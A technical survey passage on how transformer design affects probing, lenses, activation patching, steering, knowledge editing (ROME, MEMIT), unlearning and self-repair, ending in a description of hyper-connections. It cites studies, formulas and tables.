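# How Architecture Makes Language Models Easier or Harder to Probe, Edit, Unlearn and Steer

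## What it means to intervene on a language model, and how designs can be compared

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Training sets the values of their weights, which often number many billions. Developers usually change a finished model by training it further or rewording its instructions, but they can also read the vectors it computes, overwrite some of them while it runs, or alter a small, chosen part of the weights. Researchers use these methods to correct outdated facts, remove dangerous knowledge, strengthen or weaken a behaviour such as refusal, and find out which parts of a network produce a given answer.

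How well these methods work depends partly on the model's architecture, which is how the network's parts are arranged. Two equally capable models may respond very differently to the same internal change. Ease of intervention, or intervenability, is how reliably and easily an internal change produces the intended change in behaviour with few side effects.

### The standard transformer layer

Most intervention methods took shape on models that resemble GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, a study of how far one can read and edit transformers directly from their weights, trained a series of models on the plan of its smallest version: twelve layers working on vectors of 768 numbers. An embedding matrix turns each token into such a vector, and this vector is the starting value of the residual stream. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation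 of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, describe the stream as a running vector, one for each token, that every module reads from and adds back into. With $h_\ell$ for the stream entering layer $\ell$, one layer does the following:

$$u_\ell = h_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)), \qquad h_{\ell+1} = u_\ell + \mathrm{FFN}_\ell(\mathrm{LN}(u_\ell)).$$

Attention (Attn) moves information between positions. At each token, it computes a weighted mixture of information from that token and the ones before it, and adds the result to the stream. The feed-forward part (FFN, also called the MLP) works on each position separately. It multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In Oskin's models, it has 3,072 units. Each unit compares the input with a fixed pattern and adds another fixed vector to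 the stream, scaled by the strength of the match.

LN stands for LayerNorm, which rescales a vector to a standard size. In this design, called pre-norm, LayerNorm rescales the copy of the stream that each module reads and leaves the stream itself unchanged. The layer is also sequential, meaning that attention adds its result to the stream before the feed-forward part reads it. After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

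Because modules only add to the stream, the state at the top is the sum of the token's embedding, everything the attention modules added and everything the feed-forward modules added (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*). This makes the design convenient to work on, because one can remove or replace a single term, or add another. But changing an early term alters the input of every later module, so the sum for one run can't be used alone to predict the result of the next run after a change.

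Later designs have changed almost every piece of this layer. Some run attention and the feed-forward part in parallel, some carry several streams, and others replace the feed-forward part with many smaller networks and a router that selects a few of them for each token.

### Reading a model: probes, lenses and patching

A linear probe is a simple predictor trained on a frozen model's activations:

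$$\hat{c} = Wh + b,$$

where $h$ is an activation vector, $\hat{c}$ the predicted property, and $W$ and $b$ are fitted to labelled examples. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, gave 17 models sentences naming 45 cities and trained probes to predict each city's latitude and longitude. On cities held out from training the probes explained between 43 and 68 percent of the variance, and close to none once the researchers had shuffled the labels. Probes can also recover structure. Vigneaux and colleagues fitted a linear map into 64 dimensions so that the squared distance between two words approximates the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree.

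A probe doesn't change the model, but it counts among the interventions because the others often rely on one to choose the layer and direction in which to act. A probe may decode a property from activations even though the model makes no use of it. A flexible enough probe can also score well because of its own capacity to fit the labels. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) measures this second effect in cases where models answer wrongly although their activations still contain the right answer. A trained probe found the right answer readable in 27 to 31 percent of these failures, while the same kind of probe trained on randomized labels flagged 10 to 15 percent, so the signal is real but considerably smaller than the raw rate implies.

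The logit lens needs no training at all. It takes the stream at a middle layer and treats it as if it were the final state:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)\,W_U.$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that applying the logit lens amounts to setting the contributions of all remaining layers to zero. This gives sensible intermediate predictions on GPT-2, but on BLOOM and OPT 125M they found that the top prediction in more than half of the layers was often just the input token. Their tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer, $\mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$, and trains $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ so that the prediction matches the model's final output as closely as possible. The tuned lens was much more accurate than the logit lens on every model family they tried.

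Both lenses depend on a stream that layers refine step by step, and Belrose and colleagues say they designed theirs mainly for pre-norm models. The lenses depend less on attention. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) applies both to recurrent networks, which process text through a running state, and compares three architectures at the same sizes. Even where both lenses work, they can give different results. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, the sets of failures classed as readable under each lens overlapped by only 36 to 59 percent (shared items divided by all items in either set).

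Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation, not merely whether the information is present. The researcher copies an activation from one run into another and measures how the output changes. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a version called causal tracing, which uses three runs to find where a model recalls a fact. In the clean run, the model correctly completes a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the researchers add noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, and the probability of "Seattle" falls. In the third run, they keep the noise but restore a single internal state to its clean value. The resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle" is the indirect effect of that state.

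In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring one state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, feed-forward contributions had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward modules in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

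### Changing a model: steering, editing and unlearning

Steering acts at run time and leaves the weights alone. In its basic form it adds a vector $v$ to the stream at some layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v,$$

with $\alpha$ for the strength. To obtain $v$, researchers commonly take the average activation on examples that show a concept or behaviour and subtract the average on examples that do not. Wu and colleagues built a "Paris" vector in this way, and it bent a neutral story toward the Eiffel Tower while the text stayed fluent.

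A steering vector can also represent a task, such as naming antonyms. To build a function vector, researchers average the output of each selected attention head over prompts that demonstrate the task, then sum the averages. They add this vector to the residual stream. A task vector is the hidden state that such a prompt produces, and researchers substitute it for the hidden state in another run. Either vector should make the model perform the task without examples in the prompt.

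Steering works much better for some behaviours than for others, so its average success can be misleading. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied why, using 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable where the differences between the paired training examples pointed in similar directions, and where the two kinds of example lay well apart along the steering vector. Braun argues that a single direction approximates some behaviours poorly. If so, a failure to steer may come from the method as well as from the model.

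Knowledge editing changes the weights, and usually only those of a few feed-forward layers. The method that Meng and colleagues built on their tracing results, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, $W$, as a store of pairs. A key vector $k$ that encodes a subject goes in, and a value vector $Wk$ that carries facts about the subject comes out. Suppose the aim is to move the Space Needle to Paris. ROME first runs the name after a number of short random texts and averages the vectors that enter $W$ at the name's last token, which gives the key $k_*$. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" while hardly changing its predictions about what kind of thing the Space Needle is. The last step has an exact solution. Among all matrices that return $v_*$ for $k_*$, ROME picks the one that disturbs the stored pairs least:

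$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}.$$

Here $C$ summarizes the keys the layer normally receives, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*)$, which is $v_*$ as required. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda$ times the number $(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k$. This number is zero when $k$ is orthogonal to $C^{-1}k_*$ and large when $k$ resembles $k_*$, so editing a fact about one tower is most likely to affect other subjects that the layer encodes similarly.

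MEMIT, the successor method from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes thousands of facts together. With the new keys as the columns of $K_1$, and $R$ for the gap between the values wanted and the values the layer now returns, the update is

$$\Delta = R K_1^{T}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{T})^{-1},$$

where $C_0$ plays the part of $C$, with a weight that sets how strongly to protect old associations. MEMIT also spreads the work over several layers. In GPT-J, a model of six billion parameters, these are layers 3 to 8, and each takes a share of whatever change is still missing at the top of the range. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that both methods pursue one objective, preserving old pairs while memorizing new ones. ROME makes the new pair an exact requirement, while MEMIT accepts the best overall fit, and this is what lets it solve for a whole batch in one step. MEMIT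 remains a standard reference point, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses it as the representative of methods that first locate a fact and then edit it.

Unlearning has a harder target: a model that behaves as though it had never seen certain data. Retraining without the data would achieve this at enormous cost, so most methods settle for an approximation. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the usual objective:

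$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\ell(y\mid x;\theta)\big].$$

The first term is a loss on the forget set $D_f$, the second is an ordinary prediction loss on a retain set $D_r$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the simplest forget loss, gradient ascent, lowers the probability of the unwanted text, and that gradient difference adds normal training on the retain set. The objective does not specify which weights may change. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) treats this scope as a choice separate from the loss. Architecture affects this choice because it determines which parts of the model an update can be confined to.

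### What counts as success

Showing that any of these changes had an effect is the easy part of evaluating it. The MEMIT paper illustrates the criteria with an edit that makes a model say Michael Jordan plays baseball. The edit is effective if the model gives "baseball" a higher probability than "basketball" in the sentence used for the edit. It generalizes if the model also answers "baseball" to rephrased questions, and it is specific if the model still says Kobe Bryant plays basketball. The text must remain fluent, since a crude edit can make the model repeat "baseball" endlessly. Evaluations should also include retained ability, which researchers measure as the loss on ordinary held-out text or as scores on general benchmarks.

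*Empirical Study on Updating Key-Value Memories in Transformer Feed-forward Layers* (2024) shows that an edit can succeed and still have large side effects. Editing the stored values of GPT-J scored 100 percent on the edited statement and 98 percent on paraphrases, but only 6 percent on specificity, which is low when an edit has side effects. Editing the keys kept the first two scores and raised specificity to 29 percent. The three scores are usually summarized by their harmonic mean, which stays low when any one of them is low. It was 16 for the value edits and 55 for the key edits.

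Another test is whether an editing method still works when it makes many edits. When Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to write 10,000 facts into GPT-J, 97 percent of them took hold, and the model's accuracy on unrelated facts went from 27.0 to 26.6 percent. When ROME's single edits were applied one after another, 21 percent of the new facts remained and accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9 percent. Unlearning needs an even stricter test, because a model that no longer gives the forgotten answer as its first choice may give it on another try. *Leak@k* (2025) found that unlearned models still leaked the removed information when researchers sampled answers at random from the models' output probabilities.

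Oskin concludes that editability is a trade-off with no single threshold, since any edit works if it is strong enough and does no harm if it is weak enough. A fair comparison of two designs therefore has to hold either the effect or the harm fixed, for instance by measuring how large an effect can be achieved in each design for the same rise in held-out loss.

The most explicit formal measure of intervenability comes from work on concept bottleneck models. These are classifiers that first predict attributes with human names, say "has fur" or "swims", and then compute their answer from those attributes alone, so that a user can correct a wrong attribute and obtain a better answer. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, extended this to ordinary networks. Split a network $f$ at some layer, with activations $z$ below the cut and the remaining computation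 $g$ above it. Train a probe $q$ to predict the attributes from $z$. When a user supplies attribute values $c'$, look for new activations $z'$ that agree with them according to the probe and still lie close to $z$:

$$z' \in \arg\min_{\tilde z}\; \lambda\,\mathcal{L}^c\big(q(\tilde z), c'\big) + d(z,\tilde z).$$

Intervenability is then the average amount by which the intervention lowers the prediction loss:

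$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}^y(f(x), y) - \mathcal{L}^y(g(z'), y)\big].$$

A large positive value means that correcting the attributes also corrects the answers. The formula measures this intended effect well, and its distance term keeps the internal change small. It does not measure damage elsewhere, such as worse answers to questions that the intervention should not affect. The value also depends on the layer, the probe and the distribution of corrections, so a score describes the network and the procedure together. Laguna and colleagues tested the measure on image classifiers, chest X-ray classifiers and synthetic tables. A language model would need a broader version because its output is open-ended.

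Since the measure is differentiable, they could also train for it. Fine-tuning made ordinary networks considerably more responsive to corrections without changing their architecture, and on chest X-rays the fine-tuned networks overtook concept bottleneck models, which are designed for such corrections. The same architecture can thus be easy or hard to intervene on depending on its training. Before attributing a difference in intervenability to a design choice, researchers have to rule out training as the cause.

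### Three ways to compare designs

Matched training runs come closest to ruling this out. A researcher trains two models from scratch with the same data, size and schedule, changing only one design choice. Oskin varied the nonlinear function inside the feed-forward part this way, training five variants with the same depth, width, number of attention heads, parameter budget, data and schedule as the baseline.

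Even here, chance affects the results. To measure how much, Oskin trained the baseline eight times with different random seeds, which changed only the initial weights and the order of the data. Five runs converged and three did not. The legibility score in the table is the overlap between the eight tokens predicted from a unit's weights to trigger it most strongly and the eight that actually do. The last row estimates how many independent directions the first five layers use to represent tokens.

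| Measure | Range over the five converged runs | Range over the three failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 19.0 to 19.7 | 21.6 to 39.5 |
| LAMBADA accuracy (higher is better) | 0.248 to 0.274 | 0.152 to 0.214 |
| Legibility score (%) | 33.6 to 38.4 | 40.7 to 49.2 |
| Independent directions | 98.4 to 106.7 | 30.3 to 45.7 |

Every failed run looks more legible than every good one because the failed models' representations collapsed. At one layer, two of these models had only about one or two independent directions left out of 768, and with so little variety there is little to get wrong. A design that damaged training unnoticed could therefore be mistaken for one that made models easier to read. To guard against this, Oskin set the quality threshold before computing any legibility score, and reports quality next to legibility throughout. The good runs also differ from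 one another by almost five points, so a gap of that size between two designs means little if each was trained only once.

The choice of statistic also affects the comparison. A unit's triggers can be ranked by how strongly they drive it on average or by how consistently they drive it across contexts. Both methods are reasonable, but switching from one to the other changed the baseline's score by 17.8 points and one redesigned model's score by only 1.7. The redesigned model's score went from about double the baseline's to about a third higher. Such ratios can be compared across studies only if the studies used the same statistic.

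Training models for matched runs is expensive, which keeps the models small. Oskin's models have twelve layers, and an effect at this size may not persist in a model hundreds of times larger.

Converting a trained model takes less compute than training a new one. The researcher changes one component, for example by removing the normalization layers, and trains the model a little longer until its performance recovers. The original and converted models then share their training data and most of what they have learned. Some evidence suggests that brief further training leaves internal representations largely unchanged. Belrose and colleagues fitted a tuned lens to LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. The mismatch between the lens's predictions and the model's final output grew by at most 0.3 bits per byte of text.

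Steering is less stable under further training. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) found that function vectors worked better on average in models that had gone through post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, while task vectors worked worse. Extra training alone can therefore make steering work better or worse, so a sound conversion experiment includes a control model that receives the same extra training but keeps the original design. Even with this control, the converted model acquired its features under the old design, so the experiment shows what a component does in a network that learned to rely on it. A network that never had the component might be organized differently.

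Comparing model families is the easiest method, since anyone can download the models, but it gives the weakest evidence that a particular design choice caused an effect. In one of the largest such comparisons, Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, using eleven tasks such as translation, antonyms and capital cities. They compared the results with the accuracy each model reached when it saw five worked examples. With the default settings from the original research, function vectors recovered 90 percent of that accuracy in 20 percent of the combinations of model and task. An extensive search over settings raised the share to 52 percent. The share for task vectors was 35 percent.

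Da Silva and colleagues also tested DoLa, a method that uses the logit lens to favour tokens whose probability rises between an early layer and the last. Its inventors had reported results only for the first Llama family. On a single-answer test of truthfulness, DoLa raised the accuracy of Llama 7B from 26 to 32 percent and that of Pythia 6.9B by three points. Of the other eight models, five did not change and three got worse. DoLa is based on the idea that factual knowledge builds up gradually from layer to layer, but in the models Da Silva and colleagues examined, the probabilities of right and wrong answers both stayed low and then jumped at the same layer.

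To explain these differences, Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' number of layers and attention heads, vocabulary size, vector width, type of attention, activation function and context length, and found no discernible pattern. This is weaker evidence against an influence of architecture than it may seem. They did not compare where normalization sits, whether the embeddings are tied or whether blocks run in parallel, and they acknowledge that every model had its own training data and optimization. In the one clear outlier, Gemma 2 9B, the top token under the logit lens already had a probability of nearly 1 in the early layers. Da Silva and colleagues mention a possible reason, which is that its developers had trained it to imitate a larger model. But Gemma 2 also normalizes both the input and the output of each module, and a comparison of finished models cannot separate the effects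 of the two.

Better controls remove some of these problems, as Wu and colleagues demonstrated in an audit of 17 models from five families. A common procedure adds a raw steering vector at a fixed layer with a fixed coefficient and records the probability of the target word's first token. Under this procedure larger models in the Qwen3 series seemed steadily easier to steer. The audit imposed stricter rules:

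- The researchers chose the layer and the strength on one set of concepts and scored them on another.
- They set the strength relative to the size of the model's own activations.
- A "Paris" vector had to raise Paris words relative to Tokyo words, a "Tokyo" vector had to do the reverse, and random vectors had to do neither.
- They compared every score with a null distribution and reported confidence intervals.

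Steering still worked at every size, but the trend was no longer significant. The estimated slope was 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95 percent interval from −0.11 to 0.73, so a moderate rise is still possible. Correcting any one of the units, the readout or the fixed setting removed the apparent law. With the fixed setting, at a layer two thirds of the way up, the share of concepts that passed all tests jumped between 25 and 88 percent from one model size to the next, but it stayed between 71 and 100 percent when settings were chosen on held-out concepts. The best layer was about four fifths of the way up in all of these models.

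But no control of this sort can make the families alike. In the same audit, Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had a steering effect of 29.4, while Qwen3-4B, almost the same size, had 6.9. The two differ in architecture, but they also differ in developer and training data, and only the Phi model had been instruction-tuned. The fourfold gap is a reason to run a matched experiment, but until someone does, we can infer very little about design from it.

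Although differences in data, size and layout spoil such comparisons, a result that persists across them probably does not depend on any one of them. Wu and colleagues could read a map of the world from all 17 models. Vigneaux and colleagues probed five transformers, including BERT, which uses the context on both sides of a word, and GPT-J, which runs its attention and feed-forward parts in parallel. In all five, the probe recovered grammatical links less well when the two words were further apart. Its performance fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then almost levelled off.

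## A single residual stream: how far a written change travels

An additive stream gives every written change a direct route to the output. Write $F_\ell$ for everything that layer $\ell$ adds to the stream, attention and feed-forward part together. Two layers then compute

$$h_3 = h_1 + F_1(h_1) + F_2\big(h_1 + F_1(h_1)\big).$$

Now add a small vector $v$ to $h_1$. A layer responds to a small change in its input roughly linearly, through a matrix of slopes $J_\ell$ (its Jacobian), so the change at the top is

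$$\Delta h_3 \approx (I + J_2)(I + J_1)\,v = v + J_1v + J_2v + J_2J_1v.$$

The first term is the direct path, on which $v$ arrives unchanged. The next two are each layer's response to $v$, and the last is layer 2's response to layer 1's response. Twelve layers give 4,096 terms, only one of which is $v$ itself. If each layer replaced its input instead of adding to it, only the last term would remain, and $v$ could affect the output only by passing through every layer's transformation.

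The direct path also means that a direction written at one depth can be read at another. Oskin showed this on the twelve-layer baseline. He chose a feed-forward unit in layer 10, used its weights to work out which direction in the stream would activate it, and added that direction at layer 8. The unit's activation rose by 24 standard deviations, and the token it promotes, "around", rose from rank 1,116 to rank 32 in the model's predictions. With the unit's output switched off, the same change moved the token only from rank 981 to 869, so about 90 percent of the effect had passed through this unit. The average over twelve units was 86 percent.

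The stream has room for such signals. In the middle layers, the baseline's states vary along the equivalent of 170 to 195 of their 768 dimensions, and these dimensions are largely the same from layer to layer. A random direction therefore lies mostly outside the space in use, although its projection onto that space is still about half its length.

### How much of a write reaches the output

The other terms in the expansion cause the problem, because their number grows with every layer above the write. To measure their effect, Oskin added a vector at 10 percent of token positions just before a chosen layer, then compared the state before the final normalization with the same state in an untouched run. The vector's length was one tenth of the stream's median length at the point where it was added. Survival is the cosine between the resulting change and the original vector, so 1 means the change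 still points the same way. Spill is the typical size of the change at positions where no vector was added, divided by its typical size at positions where one was added.

The model's layers are numbered from 0 to 11. A write just before layer 2 had a survival of 0.11, while a write just before layer 11 had a survival between 0.33 and 0.81, depending on the kind of direction. Spill fell from 0.40 for writes at layer 0 to 0.04 for writes at layer 11. Random directions survived best at every depth, as expected if the model has no components built to respond to them.

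If $v$ arrives intact, a survival of 0.11 means that the model's response to $v$ is about nine times as long as $v$ and points in a different direction, not that nine tenths of $v$ has disappeared. For a write before layer 3, the cosine was 0.89 after one layer, 0.70 after three and 0.25 after nine. None of the maps Oskin fitted could predict the direction of the response. Since the stream usually grows with depth, an early write of fixed length also makes up less of the final state.

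Oskin advises editing in the last third of the stack, but not in the final layer. That layer partly uses up directions that point straight at an output token, and no later layer can read what is written there. This advice fits the audit by Wu and colleagues, in which the best steering layer was about four fifths of the way up. Early writes can still work, although low survival makes their effects harder to predict and confine. When Oskin multiplied the activations of single units by four, the tokens they promote became more likely at every depth tested, including layer 0.

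These depth figures come only from the small GPT-2-style baseline, so we should be careful about applying the "last third" to a model with 60 or 80 layers. Twelve outside models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, were used to repeat a different analysis, of which components a prediction depends on. In those models, between 2 and 16 components at a position were enough to reproduce a typical prediction, and contributions against the predicted token again cancelled most of those in its favour.

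In many newer models, a layer removes part of what the previous layer wrote. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the contributions of adjacent layers over about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, these contributions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the stack. Contributions of layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

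In the expansion, such a correction by layer 2 cancels the direct path exactly when $J_2v = -v$. In Llama 3.1 8B, Patrawala and colleagues split each layer's contribution into directions according to how the next layer responded. Many of the strongest directions had a response close to −1, a full reversal, while others had a response near +0.5 and so grew. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. This may be why steering sometimes takes extreme strengths, up to ten times a feature's highest natural value in one earlier study, but Patrawala and colleagues did not test the explanation by steering.

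This correction seems to come from training, since the architecture alone does not produce it. It was missing from OLMo 7B after 5 percent of training and had begun to appear by 21 percent. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lack it, so it may have little to do with the losses in Oskin's baseline.

### Self-repair

Removing a component also writes to the stream, because it subtracts the component's output. The removal's direct effect is the change in a token's logit when everything else stays fixed, and its total effect is the change when the later layers recompute. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger, since removing a component should also disrupt the components that depend on it.

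Researchers ran a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. When they replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 increased its support for the answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading token, lowered it less. Together these two responses, a form of compensation called self-repair, restored about 70 percent of the lost logit at middle layers.

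Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads and used general training text instead of factual prompts. Self-repair appeared across model families and sizes, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the original loss. They also identified a cause that involves no later attention or feed-forward layer. The final LayerNorm divides the stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the divisor falls to $S'$ and every remaining contribution grows. For a head with no later modules to affect, the logit changes by

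$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. The first term is positive when the stream shrinks and the original logit is positive, and it offsets part of the loss. RMSNorm, the simpler variant in many newer models, has the same effect.

To extend an example from Rushing and Nanda, suppose a component P adds 2.0 to the right answer's logit. A later suppressor reads what P wrote and cancels 70 percent of it. A backup component adds 0.4 only when P is removed. Removing P also shrinks the stream, so that $S/S' = 1.02$.

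| Contribution to the answer's logit | Intact model | P removed |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 | 0 |
| Suppressor | −1.4 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | 0.4 |
| Everything else | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Sum | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Logit after the change in normalization | 3.6 | 3.47 |

P wrote 2.0, but removing it weakens the answer by only 0.13. Ranking components by the damage their removal does would place P below a component that writes 0.5 and has no backup. Deleting P to stop the model giving this answer would leave the answer almost as strong as before. The backup looks useless too, because removing it from the intact model changes nothing. But the direct effect of 2.0 overstates P's contribution, since the suppressor cancels 1.4 of it even in normal operation.

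Discrepancies can be large in practice. In Oskin's baseline, removing the 4, 16 or 64 strongest contributors to a prediction lowered its logit by only 42 to 50 percent of the sum of their contributions. Oskin recommends measuring the gap between the logits of the target token and its strongest competitor, because an equal shift in all logits leaves that gap unchanged. Rushing and Nanda suggest holding the LayerNorm scale fixed and not replacing outputs with zeros, which changes the stream's length most. They are less worried about searches that only sort components into important and unimportant, since a few components matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even when their scores are heavily reduced.

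Finding hidden backups requires a different procedure. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) first removes the main components, then ranks the others by how much more damage their removal does than it did before. In the example, the backup's score would rise from zero to about 0.4. The method recovered the known backup heads in a well-studied name-completion task, and the tests also covered eight models outside the GPT-2 family.

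### What causes the repair

The researchers who first described backup heads, in GPT-2 Small, suspected that they were caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it does not rely on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be a necessary cause. They conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks components and so favors redundancy. Testing whether dropout strengthens self-repair would require matched training runs with and without it.

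Estimates of LayerNorm's share differ widely. Rushing and Nanda estimate it at about 30 percent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They counted only the 2 percent of tokens where the head mattered most and capped each token's share between 0 and 100 percent, and they treat the result as an indication, not a precise measurement. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, 2026) attribute at most 4.5 percent of the response they audited to renormalization. They replaced the values of one or two neurons with those from a prompt with the opposite answer, which probably changes the stream's length much less than removing a head does.

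Their main result concerns the suppressors. Ahmad and colleagues asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried over half of the verdict. They then varied the true-or-false signal in those neurons gradually, from its normal value through neutral to the opposite answer. A backup that switches on in an emergency should do nothing until the signal falls past some point. Instead, the contributions of later components changed along a nearly straight line:

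$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 in the normal run, 0 at neutral and −1 at the opposite answer. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the main neurons. Their opposition was already present in the intact model, and removing the signal released it. The proportion may not hold for components in general, because the researchers had picked ones whose weights visibly promote or suppress words for truth and falsity.

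Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the sources of the repair on a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten most helpful heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.32 came from weaker suppression by known suppressor heads, 0.51 from changes in all other heads and feed-forward layers, and the remaining 0.14 or so from normalization. The 0.51 may not all come from true backups, since it would also include any suppressors the researchers had not identified.

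Self-repair may also weaken as models grow. Gupta and colleagues compared six models of the Pythia series, trained on the same data in the same order. They removed enough heads from each model to take away 0.5 logits of direct support. The 410-million-parameter model recovered the entire loss and ended slightly above its starting point. In the 12-billion-parameter model, 0.38 of the 0.5 logits stayed lost. The smaller model had more suppression to release, equal to about 25 percent of its normal margin between the two names, compared with 5 percent in the larger model. The trend also appeared in the OPT series. If it holds beyond this one task, removing a component may damage a large model even when removing a similar one seems safe in a small model.

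### A check on depth: editing one band of layers at a time

In *LSTMem*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how depth affects weight edits in Qwen3.5-2B, a 24-layer model. They wrote 19,086 facts into it using LoRA, which trains small low-rank additions to existing weight matrices, and confined the additions to the first, middle or last eight layers. Each band had 835,584 trainable parameters and the same training schedule. They wrote the facts one after another, tested each right after writing it, and started again from a fresh copy of the model after every 512 facts.

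| Layers edited | New fact recalled (%) | Recalled when rephrased (%) | Unrelated fact kept (%) | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 56.89 | 51.57 | 94.40 | 63.08 |
| 9–16 | 63.15 | 60.06 | 92.70 | 69.33 |
| 17–24 | 64.81 | 63.64 | 74.60 | 67.34 |

Early edits took hold least well, as the survival measurements would suggest. Late edits took hold best but damaged unrelated facts much more, so the middle band had the best overall score. The damage from late edits is consistent with the low spill of late writes in Oskin's model. Spill measures how much a vector added at chosen positions affects other positions in the same text, whereas a weight update is active on every prompt, including those about other subjects.

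The study is a limited test of the depth claim. Shi and colleagues changed only the attention layers' projection matrices, while ROME and MEMIT change feed-forward weights. Three quarters of the layers in Qwen3.5-2B use linear attention, a variant that takes less compute and is not part of the standard design. The training objective also protected the same unrelated fact that was used to test retention, so the retention figures are probably too high, and the late band did badly even with this protection.

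Another reason for ROME and MEMIT to avoid the top layers is that they write a fact at the last token of the subject's name, and the model usually gives the answer several tokens later. Attention in some later layer has to carry the fact to the answer. This is the same spread between positions that makes an early steering vector hard to confine.

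## Several residual streams and learned connections across depth

In a standard transformer, a vector added to the residual stream reaches every later layer with the same weight. Two newer designs replace that fixed weight with learned ones. Hyper-connections carry several residual streams and learn how to combine them, while Attention Residuals let each layer draw on the outputs of particular earlier layers. In either design, a researcher must choose which vector to read or change, and later layers may receive much or little of the change.

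### From one stream to several

A model with hyper-connections copies each token's embedding into $n$ streams, usually four. We can stack the streams as the rows of a matrix $X$. Three sets of weights then surround every attention or feed-forward module $F$:

- The read weights $H_{pre}$, one number per stream, combine the streams into a single vector of normal width, which the module normalizes and takes as its input.
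- The write weights $H_{post}$, also one per stream, set how much of the module's output goes into each stream.
- The mixing matrix $H_{res}$, with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, replaces each stream with a weighted combination of all the streams.

Together they give the update

$$X' = H_{res}X + H_{post}^{T}\,F(H_{pre}X).$$

With one stream and every weight equal to 1, this is the ordinary residual update. In most versions the weights also vary from token to token, because the model computes them from the current contents of the streams. An injected vector can therefore change the weights applied to it.

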